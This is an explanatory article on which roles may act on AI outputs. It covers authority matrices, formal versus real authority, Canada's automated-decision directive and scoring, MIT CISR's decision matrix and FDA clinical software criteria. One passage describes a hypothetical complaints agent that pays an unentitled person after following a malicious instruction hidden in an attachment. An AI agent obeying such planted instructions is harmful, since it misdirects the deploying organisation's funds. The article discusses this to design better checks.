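# Who may act on an AI output: how organisations set, record and check authority by role

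## What it means to be authorised to act on an AI output

A person is authorised to act on an AI output when their role gives them the right to take a consequential action based on it. Suppose a hospital uses software that estimates each arriving patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician on duty may use the score to choose treatment, while the receptionist, who sees the same score, may only pass it on. A receptionist who sends a patient home because of a low score exceeds their authority even if the score is right, because the hospital never gave the reception desk the power to discharge anyone.

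An AI output is anything an AI system produces that someone could act on, such as a score, an alert, a match, a draft, a recommendation, a code change or a proposed action. Acting on an output means responding to it by taking or triggering a step that has consequences; just reading it does not count. A role is a position with defined duties and powers, regardless of who fills it. A receptionist has a role, and an organisation can also give one to a software agent, a program that carries out tasks by choosing and using tools such as a database or a payment system.

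### Correctness, access, software permission and the right to act

Even if the score is correct, the receptionist can see it, and the software lets the receptionist close the patient's visit, the receptionist may not have the right to close it. Each of these is a separate question.

The word "authorization" causes some of the confusion because in computer security it usually means a check that software makes before carrying out a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this check from authentication, which only establishes who or what sent the request. An agent can present a valid credential and still lack the delegated authority for the specific action it is attempting.

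An action may pass a software permission check and still not be authorised. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to issue refunds up to a set amount. A refund below the limit goes through even if company rules require a manager's involvement or the customer's consent. The paper treats this as a limitation of standard authorisation software, which seems too strong, since some access-control systems can evaluate context and obligations, and a manager's approval could be one of the conditions. But the organisation has to decide that the condition applies before anyone can program it.

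Ability is a poor guide to the right to act. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, points out that being able to give medication does not in itself permit a robot to do so in a clinic. Permission depends on the place, the people there and the supervision available, so a robot that works alone in a warehouse may need closer control in a care home, even though its capabilities are the same.

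### Why a correct output can still be misused

Correctness and authority vary independently, which gives four cases for the sepsis score.

| | The person has authority to act | The person lacks authority to act |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is correct** | The score is rightly high. The physician examines the patient and starts treatment. | The score is rightly low. The receptionist sends the patient home, and the patient comes to no harm. |
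| **The output is incorrect** | The score is wrongly low. The physician relies on it and delays treatment. | The score is wrongly low. The receptionist sends home a patient who has sepsis. |

The receptionist cannot distinguish the case in the top-right cell, which people are inclined to forgive, from the one below it, because the screen shows a low score in both. Suppose the score is right for 98 of every 100 low-scoring patients. A receptionist who discharges all 100 would have an excellent record but would send two people home with sepsis. A physician might also miss those two, but can examine them, order a blood test and overrule the score.

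*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on human use of AI advice, reports a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who follows an accurate system every time will perform well, but under this definition they are complying rather than relying on it appropriately.

The discharge decision must also take account of things that a correct estimate of sepsis risk leaves out, such as whether the patient has another urgent condition or lives alone. If something later goes wrong, the patient is owed an explanation from a person who had the duty to weigh those things. The harmless discharge removed that protection, even though nobody needed it that day.

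Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artifact Creation*, a survey of AI systems that build documents, software and other deliverables, treat correctness and authority as separate questions. Evidence can support an action without giving the system permission to take it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) formally separates the two by scoring how far an agent's behaviour falls short of the best available only when that behaviour is within its authority. Behaviour outside that authority counts as a different kind of violation, which good results cannot offset.

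The bottom-left cell is the opposite case, a bad decision by someone entitled to make it. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) describe a hypothetical public-complaints agent with authority to refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. A malicious instruction hidden in an attachment leads it to pay someone who was owed nothing. On their legal reading, the payment is still within the agent's actual authority because it was under the ceiling, and the department that deployed the agent is probably bound by it. No court has yet ruled on an agent's act as such. The remedy also differs, because the department needs better checks on what the agent reads, whereas the hospital needs to stop its receptionist from discharging patients.

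If the receptionist's record turned out to be better than the physician's, the hospital would have a good reason to change its rule. Until then, the restriction has a real drawback, since some patients wait for a physician who will only confirm what the score already showed. But changing the rule also requires authority, and the receptionist does not gain that authority by guessing correctly many times.

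### A rule with four inputs

The question of who may act can take the form of a rule:

(role, output class, action, circumstances) → act, act after review by a named role, or do not act

An output class is a group of outputs under the same rule about who may act on them. The class depends on how people use the outputs and what could result from that use, not on the technology. The sepsis score belongs to one class when it informs a patient's treatment and to another when a manager adds up a month of scores to plan staffing.

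The action has to be specific because authority over one step does not carry over to the next. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, list proposing, executing, approving, stopping and escalating among the powers a participant may or may not have. In a research team of people and software agents, a "critic" agent may find a flaw in an experiment but have no power to halt it, and its job title does not specify whether it has that power.

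Circumstances are the facts that can change the result, such as an emergency, the amount of money at stake or the age of the output. At the hospital, the receptionist may forward a score to the physician at any time. Moving a high-scoring patient up the queue might require review by the triage nurse, except during a major accident, when the emergency plan lets the receptionist do it immediately. The receptionist may never send a patient home. Approvals can also become outdated. Wang and colleagues recommend withdrawing an approval when a source, requirement or permission behind it changes, until someone has rechecked the affected part.

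Whether someone is authorised to act on an output does not depend on the system's confidence in it. Wang and colleagues argue that confidence cannot replace authority, and that review should depend on ownership and consequence, not on uncertainty alone. Reliability still matters earlier, when the organisation decides how much each role may do with a class of outputs.

An authority boundary separates what a role may do on its own with a class of output from what needs another role's review or decision. An authority matrix records these boundaries in a table of output classes against roles, where each cell lists what the role may do with that class. Some classes are restricted for every role. For example, a lead-only output may be used to start an inquiry but may not by itself justify a decision. Many police forces treat facial-recognition matches this way.

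The second result, acting after review, depends on the difference between review and approval, which is easy to lose in practice. Review is the examination of an output by someone able to detect an error and to reject or change the output. Approval is the recorded act by which an authorised role lets an action proceed, often at an approval gate, a point in a process where the action cannot continue until a named role approves it. A physician who clicks "confirm" on forty scores in a row has approved all of them but may not have reviewed any. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) therefore asks that the person approving have access to the relevant uncertainty and a working opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action.

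Separation of duties is a rule that no one person may complete every step of a sensitive action. *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of payroll, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it.

### Formal and real authority

A matrix records who has the right to decide, but someone else may actually control the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this difference. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions.

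In their model a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Finding out takes effort, and more effort buys a higher probability. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

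*U* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own investigation. The middle term covers the cases in which she approves a proposal she knows little about. She does so because the proposal is good for her on average, while a blind choice of her own could be disastrous. Take *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9. Her own choice then prevails in 20% of cases and the subordinate's in 72%, and in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough to do anything. She holds the formal right throughout.

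In Aghion and Tirole's model, rubber-stamping is a reasonable response to ignorance, so urging people to be more careful will achieve little. They show that the subordinate's real authority grows when the superior has too many decisions to oversee or too little time for each. Both conditions are common where software produces outputs faster than people can read them.

The subordinate in their model has interests of his own, such as his career. The argument applies to software even if it has no interests, because an approver who lacks information has the same reason to accept proposals from any source that is usually right. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the model to AI and concludes that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep final approval. If the hospital's software offers the physician two treatments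 and leaves out a third, the physician still decides, but from a list the software produced.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion or to miss problems the system didn't flag, has a similar effect, and so do workplace rules. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that recommends how to share out work. In one office, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the recommendations are the default and staff must justify any departure. The same software has far more influence in the second office.

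Interviews with workers suggest that the second arrangement already exists. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found that clinicians kept the final decision and regarded overriding the AI as part of their job. In the finance cases, the system made the consequential decision and employees had to explain it to customers. In the management cases, the organisation expected people to follow the output and justify any departure from it. These accounts come from three fields and do not show how common each arrangement is. In an article for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, Promise Akwaowo, an AI governance practitioner at Royal Mail Group, similarly describes how organisations come to treat outputs as decisions when they were meant as one input among several. His example is an insurance-style claims process that approves or rejects claims within seconds because nobody defined a point at which a person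 would check the evidence.

If the software holds real authority, some of that authority belongs to whoever set the software up. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that the gap between official power and actual control increasingly lies with the people who design and configure AI agents, whom organisations seldom scrutinise as decision-makers. Park examines the vendor's influence. He compared versions of one openly available model before and after alignment training, in which a developer tunes a model towards chosen values, and found the trained version much less able to change its recommendation when the business context changed. His tests used constructed scenarios and measured what models recommend, so they don't show how often managers follow those recommendations.

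### Where the rules come from

No single standard covers who may act on an AI output. Organisations build their rules from several older traditions, each of which addresses part of the problem.

The basic idea comes from delegation of authority, in which a board or an owner gives someone else a limited power, such as spending up to a set amount, but remains answerable for its use. The law of agency adds consequences for outsiders. Under the Indian Contract Act of 1872, which Darapaneni and colleagues discuss, a principal is bound by what an agent does within the authority given. Professional licensing, by contrast, reserves certain acts, such as prescribing, for people with recognised training, so an employer's changes to a receptionist's job description cannot give the receptionist the power to prescribe.

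Access control comes from computer security and turns rules about roles into settings that software can enforce. It has traditionally covered who may open or change a record, which leaves out much of what people do after reading one. Safety law and data-protection law start from the person who could be harmed. The EU's AI Act places duties on organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and data-protection law limits the purposes for which they may use personal information. The US rule on clinical software depends partly on whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

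These traditions can conflict over the same output. For example, a nurse may have the login and the manager's approval but lack the licence. The traditions differ even more for software agents. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a combined scheme covering the data an agent may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take, but they acknowledge that no standard yet defines one.

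### When the system can act as well as advise

When a system only advises, a person decides whether to act on its output, and that person's role determines whether they are allowed to. An agent that can act removes this step. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and use credit to illustrate the differences. A model that only scores an applicant leaves the lender free to approve or refuse the application. An agent that rejects the applicant and records the refusal has both made and carried out the decision, which has different legal consequences and greater risk.

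*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that permission to act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences, and remove an opportunity for review beforehand. The organisation therefore has to settle the agent's authority before the agent produces an output, and give it a role with real limits. Telling an agent to act as a research assistant may influence what it proposes, but *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that such instructions do not by themselves create an enforceable boundary. For example, a research agent may be able to write a valid order to a stockbroker without having the authority to place it.

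Supervision becomes harder as well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows from management the concept of span of control, the limit on how many subordinates one manager can direct, and asks how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that beyond that number, the expert keeps the right to refuse but loses the knowledge needed to use it. A common response is to let agents take minor, reversible steps alone and require approval for the rest. Sorting the steps takes judgement, because a database entry that a technician can restore in seconds may already have triggered a payment or a letter that nobody can fully take back.

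## Sorting AI outputs by what could follow from acting on them

A bank might use software to summarise a customer's recent calls and transactions for an account manager to read before a meeting. If the summary includes a false claim that the customer has moved abroad, the customer can correct it within a minute. But if a compliance officer later closes the account on the basis of the same summary, the customer could lose access to their wages, and may only find out when a card payment fails.

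The model, the text and its accuracy are the same in both cases. If the bank put all customer summaries into one output class, it would have to either require review before every meeting or allow staff to close accounts based on unchecked text. The bank therefore needs one class for summaries that prepare a conversation and another for summaries that support a decision about the account.

Canada's federal government sorts outputs by how they are used. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of what is and isn't covered. The directive applies to a summary of client information that an officer uses to determine eligibility for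 a programme, but not to an AI summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues. It applies to a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers, but not to one that directs clients to government websites.

The Government of Canada's directive can apply to a system even when an officer makes the final decision. The government treats a decision as partly automated if software gives the officer a score, a recommendation or a summary. A narrower scope would have excluded software that has real influence over decisions an officer signs. The directive leaves out software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, because this requires no judgement. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own statute.

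### How Canada scores a system

The department that plans to use a system assesses it with the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The Secretariat supports the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees how the government runs. The May 2026 version of the tool has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or how the department manages that risk. A project team completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built.

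Each answer carries points. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score, *r*, of at most 169, and the mitigation answers to a score, *m*, of at most 77. The rule for combining them is:

- if *m* is below 80% of its maximum, the current score is *r*
- if *m* is 80% of its maximum or more, the current score is 0.85 × *r*

Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so a department that counts in whole points needs at least 62 to get the deduction. Dividing the current score by 169 gives the percentage that determines the impact level.

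The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* links the levels to how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. Level I decisions often have brief, reversible effects, while Level IV decisions often have irreversible and perpetual ones. Appendix C of the directive sets requirements for each level.

The latest amendments to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making listed in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* date from 24 June 2025. The peer-review requirements in the table below come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which uses the amended numbering. The requirements for human involvement and approval come from the directive's 2023 text and from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*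 (2024), the consultation draft for the amendments.

| Level | Score | Peer review before launch | Who decides individual cases | Who approves the system to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide without direct human involvement | 2023 text: no approval required. 2024 draft: assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide without direct human involvement | 2023 text: no approval required. 2024 draft: assistant deputy minister |
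| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must make the final decision | Deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts, with independent reports | A person must make the final decision | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official responsible for a programme, and a deputy head runs the whole department. The 2023 text and the draft list the same approvers for Levels III and IV, but the draft adds an approval at Levels I and II that the 2023 text did not require. The Government of Canada's summary of the final amendments reports stronger senior-level accountability but does not name the approvers.

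The draft also proposed that people should be able to override the system at every level, and that at Levels III and IV they should review its outputs for accuracy and appropriateness.

The last two columns of the table concern different acts. A deputy head approves a Level III system once, before launch, and officers then make the final decision in each case. Appendix C sets the approver's rank, but rank alone does not qualify that person to judge the outputs.

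Mabkhout (2026) explains in *Directive*, an article on Canadian administrative law, that directives of this kind generally bind officials inside the government and give outsiders no direct rights. An official who ignores one may face administrative sanctions. A court can still examine an individual decision, for example if an official applied a directive too rigidly to consider the facts of the case.

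### An invented benefits system, from answers to approver

In a hypothetical case, a federal department pays an income supplement to poor households. A new system compares claims with employers' payroll records, including those where the name or address does not quite match. When the system finds household income above the legal limit, it stops the supplement. The income limit is a clear rule, but deciding whether two records that differ slightly belong to the same person takes judgement, so the directive applies.

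The points below are invented, while the maximums come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Maximum | This system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the people served, legal authority | 22 | 12 |
| System | What it does, who built it, who is accountable | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it changes with use | 15 | 8 |
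| Decision | The type of administrative decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income; reversibility and duration | 52 | 29 |
| Data | Personal information, security, quality, bias | 55 | 26 |
| Total | | 169 | 92 |

The team also earns 61 mitigation points for measures such as audit trails, consultation and a way for claimants to challenge a decision. That is one point too few for the deduction, so the current score stays at 92, or 54.4% of 169, which puts the system at Level III. At that level, the department must consult at least one expert, an officer must make the final decision to stop each payment, and the deputy head must approve the system before it goes live.

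Suppose the team holds one more consultation and earns a 62nd point. The current score falls to 78.2, or 46.3%, and the system drops from Level III to Level II. The software may now stop payments without direct human involvement, and the system no longer needs the deputy head's approval. The same drop is possible for any raw score between 51% and about 59%.

Having an officer decide each case is a protection, and good scores on other protections are a weak reason to remove it. This holds even though a department that has prepared audit trails and an appeal route probably does run a safer system, and even though a small difference in score can change the result in any scoring system with bands. The questionnaire's deduction is separate from the requirements in Appendix C. Carrying out those requirements does not lower a system's level once it has been set, and only a new assessment can change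 it.

Because the score adds points from every area, it combines how badly a decision could hurt someone with facts about how the department built and runs the system. The decision and impact areas have a combined maximum of 60 points, or 35.5% of the total. A system with the worst possible answers in both would remain at Level II unless it gained about 26 more points for its data, its algorithm and the other areas. Most systems that do serious harm would probably gain those points, since they tend to use personal data on vulnerable people.

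The weights are also judgements, since the Treasury Board assigned points by considering how significant each question was relative to the others, according to an article that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute republished. The original, World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), reports that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress. A 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so raw scores from different years are not directly comparable.

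### The MIT CISR decision matrix

In June 2026 the Center for Information Systems Research at the MIT Sloan School of Management (MIT CISR) published *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, which gives companies a method for sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer and high when several interpretations are reasonable. Risk is high when a wrong decision would have a significant financial, operational or reputational impact, often one that is hard to reverse.

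The two dimensions give four types of decision, and MIT CISR divides the work for each type into three activities. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Acting includes gathering information, generating options, authorising a step and carrying it out. Learning means monitoring the results, answering for them and changing the system in response.

| Decision type | Ambiguity and risk | Who frames | Who acts | Who learns |
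|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low ambiguity, low risk | People set the rules in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner monitors patterns |
| Consequential | Low ambiguity, high risk | Leaders set risk tolerance and limits | AI within those limits, while people monitor and handle exceptions | A human risk owner with authority to change the system |
| Exploratory | High ambiguity, low risk | People and AI together, revising as they go | AI, with people monitoring | The people or teams using the AI |
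| Strategic | High ambiguity, high risk | Executive sponsors | People lead, with AI supplying analysis and options | Executive sponsors |

One New Zealand, a telecommunications company, had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026. One of them turns a marketer's request into a database query that selects customers for a campaign, which has cut the time it takes to create an audience by 60%. Selecting these customers is a routine decision because the logic is clear and a mistake does little harm. Marketing teams still review the selected audiences before launching a campaign, but they may give the agent more freedom as their confidence in it grows.

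The logic of upgrading a customer's plan is clear, but the decision is consequential because an error affects what the customer pays. Leaders at One New Zealand set an absolute rule that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and the company uses this rule to decide which interactions to automate and which need a person. It introduces AI agents to small groups of customers first and checks the results before expanding. Agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app. The company concluded that sending every question to a person would slow the service without necessarily improving the outcome.

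Writing campaign ideas is exploratory because there is no single right slogan and staff can discard a bad one. Managing power use across the phone network is strategic because it involves trade-offs between reliability, cost and customer experience. Fifteen agents analyse the network data, other agents combine their findings, and people lead the decision.

One New Zealand deploys an agent only if a named business owner is accountable for its outcomes and learning. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, while a finance leader in the AI and data team developed it and looked after it day to day. The rule makes it harder for the business side to treat a bad result as someone else's technical fault. But an owner that senior will depend heavily on the person who watches the agent every day, and that person may hold the real authority.

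The evidence for the matrix is thin. MIT CISR developed it from interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The account of One New Zealand draws partly on an interview with its chief AI and data officer and on company-approved material. The briefing does not test whether the matrix improves decisions. A test would compare similar decisions made with and without it and count the errors, delays and losses. The examples do show that at least one large company can describe its decisions in the matrix's terms.

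### Where the two methods disagree

The two methods classify the invented income supplement differently. Its ambiguity is low because payroll records usually show whether a household earned more than the limit, but its risk is high because a mistake takes money from a poor family. The MIT CISR matrix classes this as a consequential decision, so the software may stop payments within set limits while people monitor it and handle the exceptions. Canada's method puts the same system, with 61 mitigation points, at Level III, where an officer must make every final decision.

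Suppose the system finds 10,000 payments to stop each month and marks 400 of them as doubtful matches. If an officer needs six minutes per case, checking only the doubtful ones takes 40 hours a month and checking them all takes 1,000. Officers could spend the 960 hours saved helping claimants. But if the system is wrong in 0.5% of the 9,600 cases it marks as certain, 48 households a month lose their supplement before anyone has looked at their file.

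The methods partly disagree because they count different losses. MIT CISR defines risk by its effect on the organisation, and a phone company can often correct a mistake with a refund. Canada's questionnaire covers the rights, health and economic interests of the people affected. A household that depends on the supplement can't get it elsewhere, and repayment three months later does not cover this month's rent. The Canadian answer is better for this case, provided officers have the time and information to catch the 48 errors. If they rush through confirming 10,000 cases, claimants whose payments should continue gain little protection and the department still pays for the officers' hours.

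### Questionnaires that teams score themselves

The people who answer Canada's questionnaire usually want their project to go ahead, and a lower score means fewer requirements. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A team that never checked how its system performs for different groups of clients could therefore score lower than a team that checked and found a problem.

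Peer review is the main safeguard against this. The Government of Canada tells reviewers to begin by validating the answers and confirming the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest, although the department chooses and may pay them. Departments must also publish their assessments, so outsiders can challenge the answers.

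But the score that reviewers would check also determines whether a system needs peer review, so a team that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the reviewers who might have caught the mistake. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system used in processing employment insurance claims, completed on an older questionnaire, shows a raw score of 30, Level I, and no peer-review requirement. That score may well be right, but the directive did not require the department to have an outside expert confirm it.

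The 2024 draft would require the department to approve the assessment before publishing it, but the approval would normally come from the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, who has an interest in its launch. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be a stronger fix, as would having outsiders review a random sample of Level I assessments.

### Outputs that move to a riskier use

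A correct classification can become wrong when someone finds a new use for the output, as happened with the bank's customer summary. The same seems to be happening at One New Zealand, where marketing teams first used agents to draft content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish and adapt to customers' behaviour. MIT CISR describes this as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions and says it raises new questions about governance and accountability. The company has also gradually let its network agents act more often without a person in between, so outputs that once informed a decision may now trigger an action.

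Canada's answer is to reassess the system. Departments must review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. The Government of Canada lists changes significant enough to require an updated assessment:

- improving the system's analytical capabilities
- changing which clients it affects
- using it to deliver a related or different service

A department does not have to repeat the more than 100 questions after routine maintenance, a security patch, a move to a different host, or retraining that leaves the system's capabilities and functioning largely the same. This keeps the burden reasonable, since a department that had to repeat them after every patch would soon stop taking them seriously.

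Rescoring works when somebody plans the change and recognises it as one. If the income-supplement department decided to use its matching system to investigate fraud as well, the project would need a budget and a manager, and either could prompt a new assessment. But the compliance officer at the bank can make such a change by copying a paragraph from one file into another. A check linked to software releases would miss this because no software has changed.

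The bank could require a separate form for each account closure, and the form would have to include the original evidence instead of a summary. It could also give each summary a named owner and a stated permitted use, both of which should go in the written record of the rule. It also helps to check what happens afterwards. The 2024 draft would require departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which people overrode the system, and to use them to identify problems. The bank would learn from a sudden run of complaints about closed accounts that its meeting notes were being used for a second purpose, though some customers would already have suffered the consequences.

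### Small decisions that add up

Classifying decisions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. The public-complaints agent that Darapaneni and colleagues imagined could make a thousand refunds at its limit of 5,000 rupees, 5 million in all, without breaking the rule. The organisation can deal with this by adding a running total to the rule. For example, the agent might issue refunds on its own until the day's total reaches 100,000 rupees, after which a manager reviews each one.

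Effects that build up on one person are harder to see. Suppose a benefits office uses software to order its queue, check forms for missing fields and set deadlines for replies. Each step looks minor, but a claimant may wait weeks because the software put her file near the back, then be asked to complete a field that did not apply to her, with a deadline that passes while she is in hospital. She loses the benefit although nobody decided she was ineligible.

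The Canadian directive partly covers this case. It applies to systems that make one decision in a series leading to the final one, such as sorting applications by machine-defined criteria, but not to checking that a form is complete, which the government treats as clerical work. In the MIT CISR matrix, the human process owner who monitors patterns in routine decisions might notice that many claimants drop out after a request for more information.

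That depends on one owner being able to see the whole sequence. If the queue, the form check and the deadlines belong to three teams, each team can report good results while claimants get lost between the steps. One New Zealand's rule would not prevent this by itself, because it assigns an owner to each agent. The benefits office would also need to make someone responsible for the claimant's whole application, with the power to change any of the three steps.

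## Deciding which roles may act on which outputs

Once an organisation has sorted its AI outputs into classes, it has to decide what each role may do with each class. Four tests help with that decision:

- Does the role have a mandate to take this decision?
- Does the person in the role have the competence, and any licence, that the decision needs?
- Can they see enough information to judge the output?
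- Are they independent of whoever produced it?

Suppose an insurer's software recommends paying £8,000 for storm damage to a roof. The claims handler may approve up to £5,000, so he has no mandate to pay, however much he knows about roofs. His manager may approve up to £20,000, but she has never inspected a roof and sees only the recommended sum. A surveyor in the same office has the skill and the photographs, but she chose which ones to give the software, so she would be checking her own work.

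Nobody in that office passes all four tests, but the insurer can combine roles. The manager could approve the payment after a second surveyor, who had no part in preparing the claim, has examined the photographs and the sum.

When a role fails a test, the insurer can see what to change. It can raise the handler's limit, add the photographs to the manager's screen or train its staff, but it can't issue a licence that the law requires. If the role lacks independence, the insurer usually needs another person, preferably one whose pay and reputation don't depend on the output being right.

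The last three tests can be looser when a mistake could do little harm. A handler who reads an AI summary before a phone call doesn't need an independent check, but a refusal that leaves a family without a roof probably justifies one. The mandate requirement can't be loosened, because skill and information can't replace a mandate.

### Software that a health professional can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out the information test in detail for one kind of user, the health professional. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. FDA issued it on 6 January 2026, replacing a stricter 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but a developer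 whose product counts as a device may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

Software falls outside the definition of a device only if its intended purpose meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
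3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's inputs. A radiologist's written report is medical information, while the scan is an image. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device.

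Criteria 3 and 4 both require the user to be a health professional. FDA defines this as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to administer health care, which includes nurses, pharmacists and respiratory therapists as well as physicians. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, even if it shows them the same list of treatments a physician would see. The exclusion depends on the user being able to notice a bad recommendation and reject it. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* gives a similar reason: a professional can compare a questionable answer with other clinical information, while a patient may rely on it more heavily.

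A licence is only a rough guide to competence. A dentist and a respiratory therapist both meet FDA's definition of a health care professional, but neither would normally choose a chemotherapy drug. FDA narrows the group by asking developers to state which professionals a product is for.

The criteria determine which products FDA regulates as devices, but they give no one the authority to act on an output. State licensing law and the hospital determine who may prescribe. A hospital would be misreading the guidance if it took "non-device" to mean that any clinician could act on the output.

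### What independent review requires

To meet Criterion 4, FDA recommends that developers give the professional the following, in plain language where it needs explaining:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs, how to obtain it and what quality it must have
- how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data used and the results of clinical studies
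- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

Developers may use another approach if it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation. FDA asks for background on that basis even when the software is proprietary. It also asks developers to put the most useful details first and avoid overloading the reader.

Two of FDA's examples differ mainly in what the physician can see. In one, software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient. It provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings for each drug, so the physician can check the ranking. The software is not a device if it meets the other criteria. In the other example, software ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but provides neither the full reports nor the best-matching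 studies. The physician cannot check this ranking, even if it is as accurate as the first, so the software is a device.

FDA describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Although the developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, it is still a device because the physician can't tell which details of the patient's record the software used, which variables mattered most, or whether the training cases resembled her patients in breast density or ethnicity.

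A busy clinician may be unable to use information even when it is available. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, call for studies of how software should hand a case to a clinician, including whether to list many possible diagnoses or only the most likely. A clinician given too little information could miss a patient's problem, while too much could hide the important detail or lead to needless tests.

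### Why urgency and automation count against a product

FDA also considers how automated the software is and how quickly the professional must decide. It is concerned about automation bias, which it expects to increase in urgent situations because the professional has less time to consider other information. It therefore treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing Criterion 4, even if the documentation is excellent.

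The guidance pairs examples of similar software, one regulated and the other not. In their webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) identify the criterion that each regulated version fails.

| Subject | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates it as a device | Criterion failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular risk | Predicts future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | 4 |
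| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment | 4 |
| Lung transplant | Estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year, for planning | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | 4 |
| Antibiotics | Recommends a specific drug from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
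| Radiology report | Drafts a summary and a diagnosis from the radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image | 1 |

A physician who receives a long-term cardiovascular estimate can repeat the blood pressure reading, look up the studies and discuss the result at the next appointment. An estimate for the next 24 hours leaves little time for any of this. The FDA's list of devices also includes software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raise an alarm, so a hospital's sepsis alert would normally count as a device.

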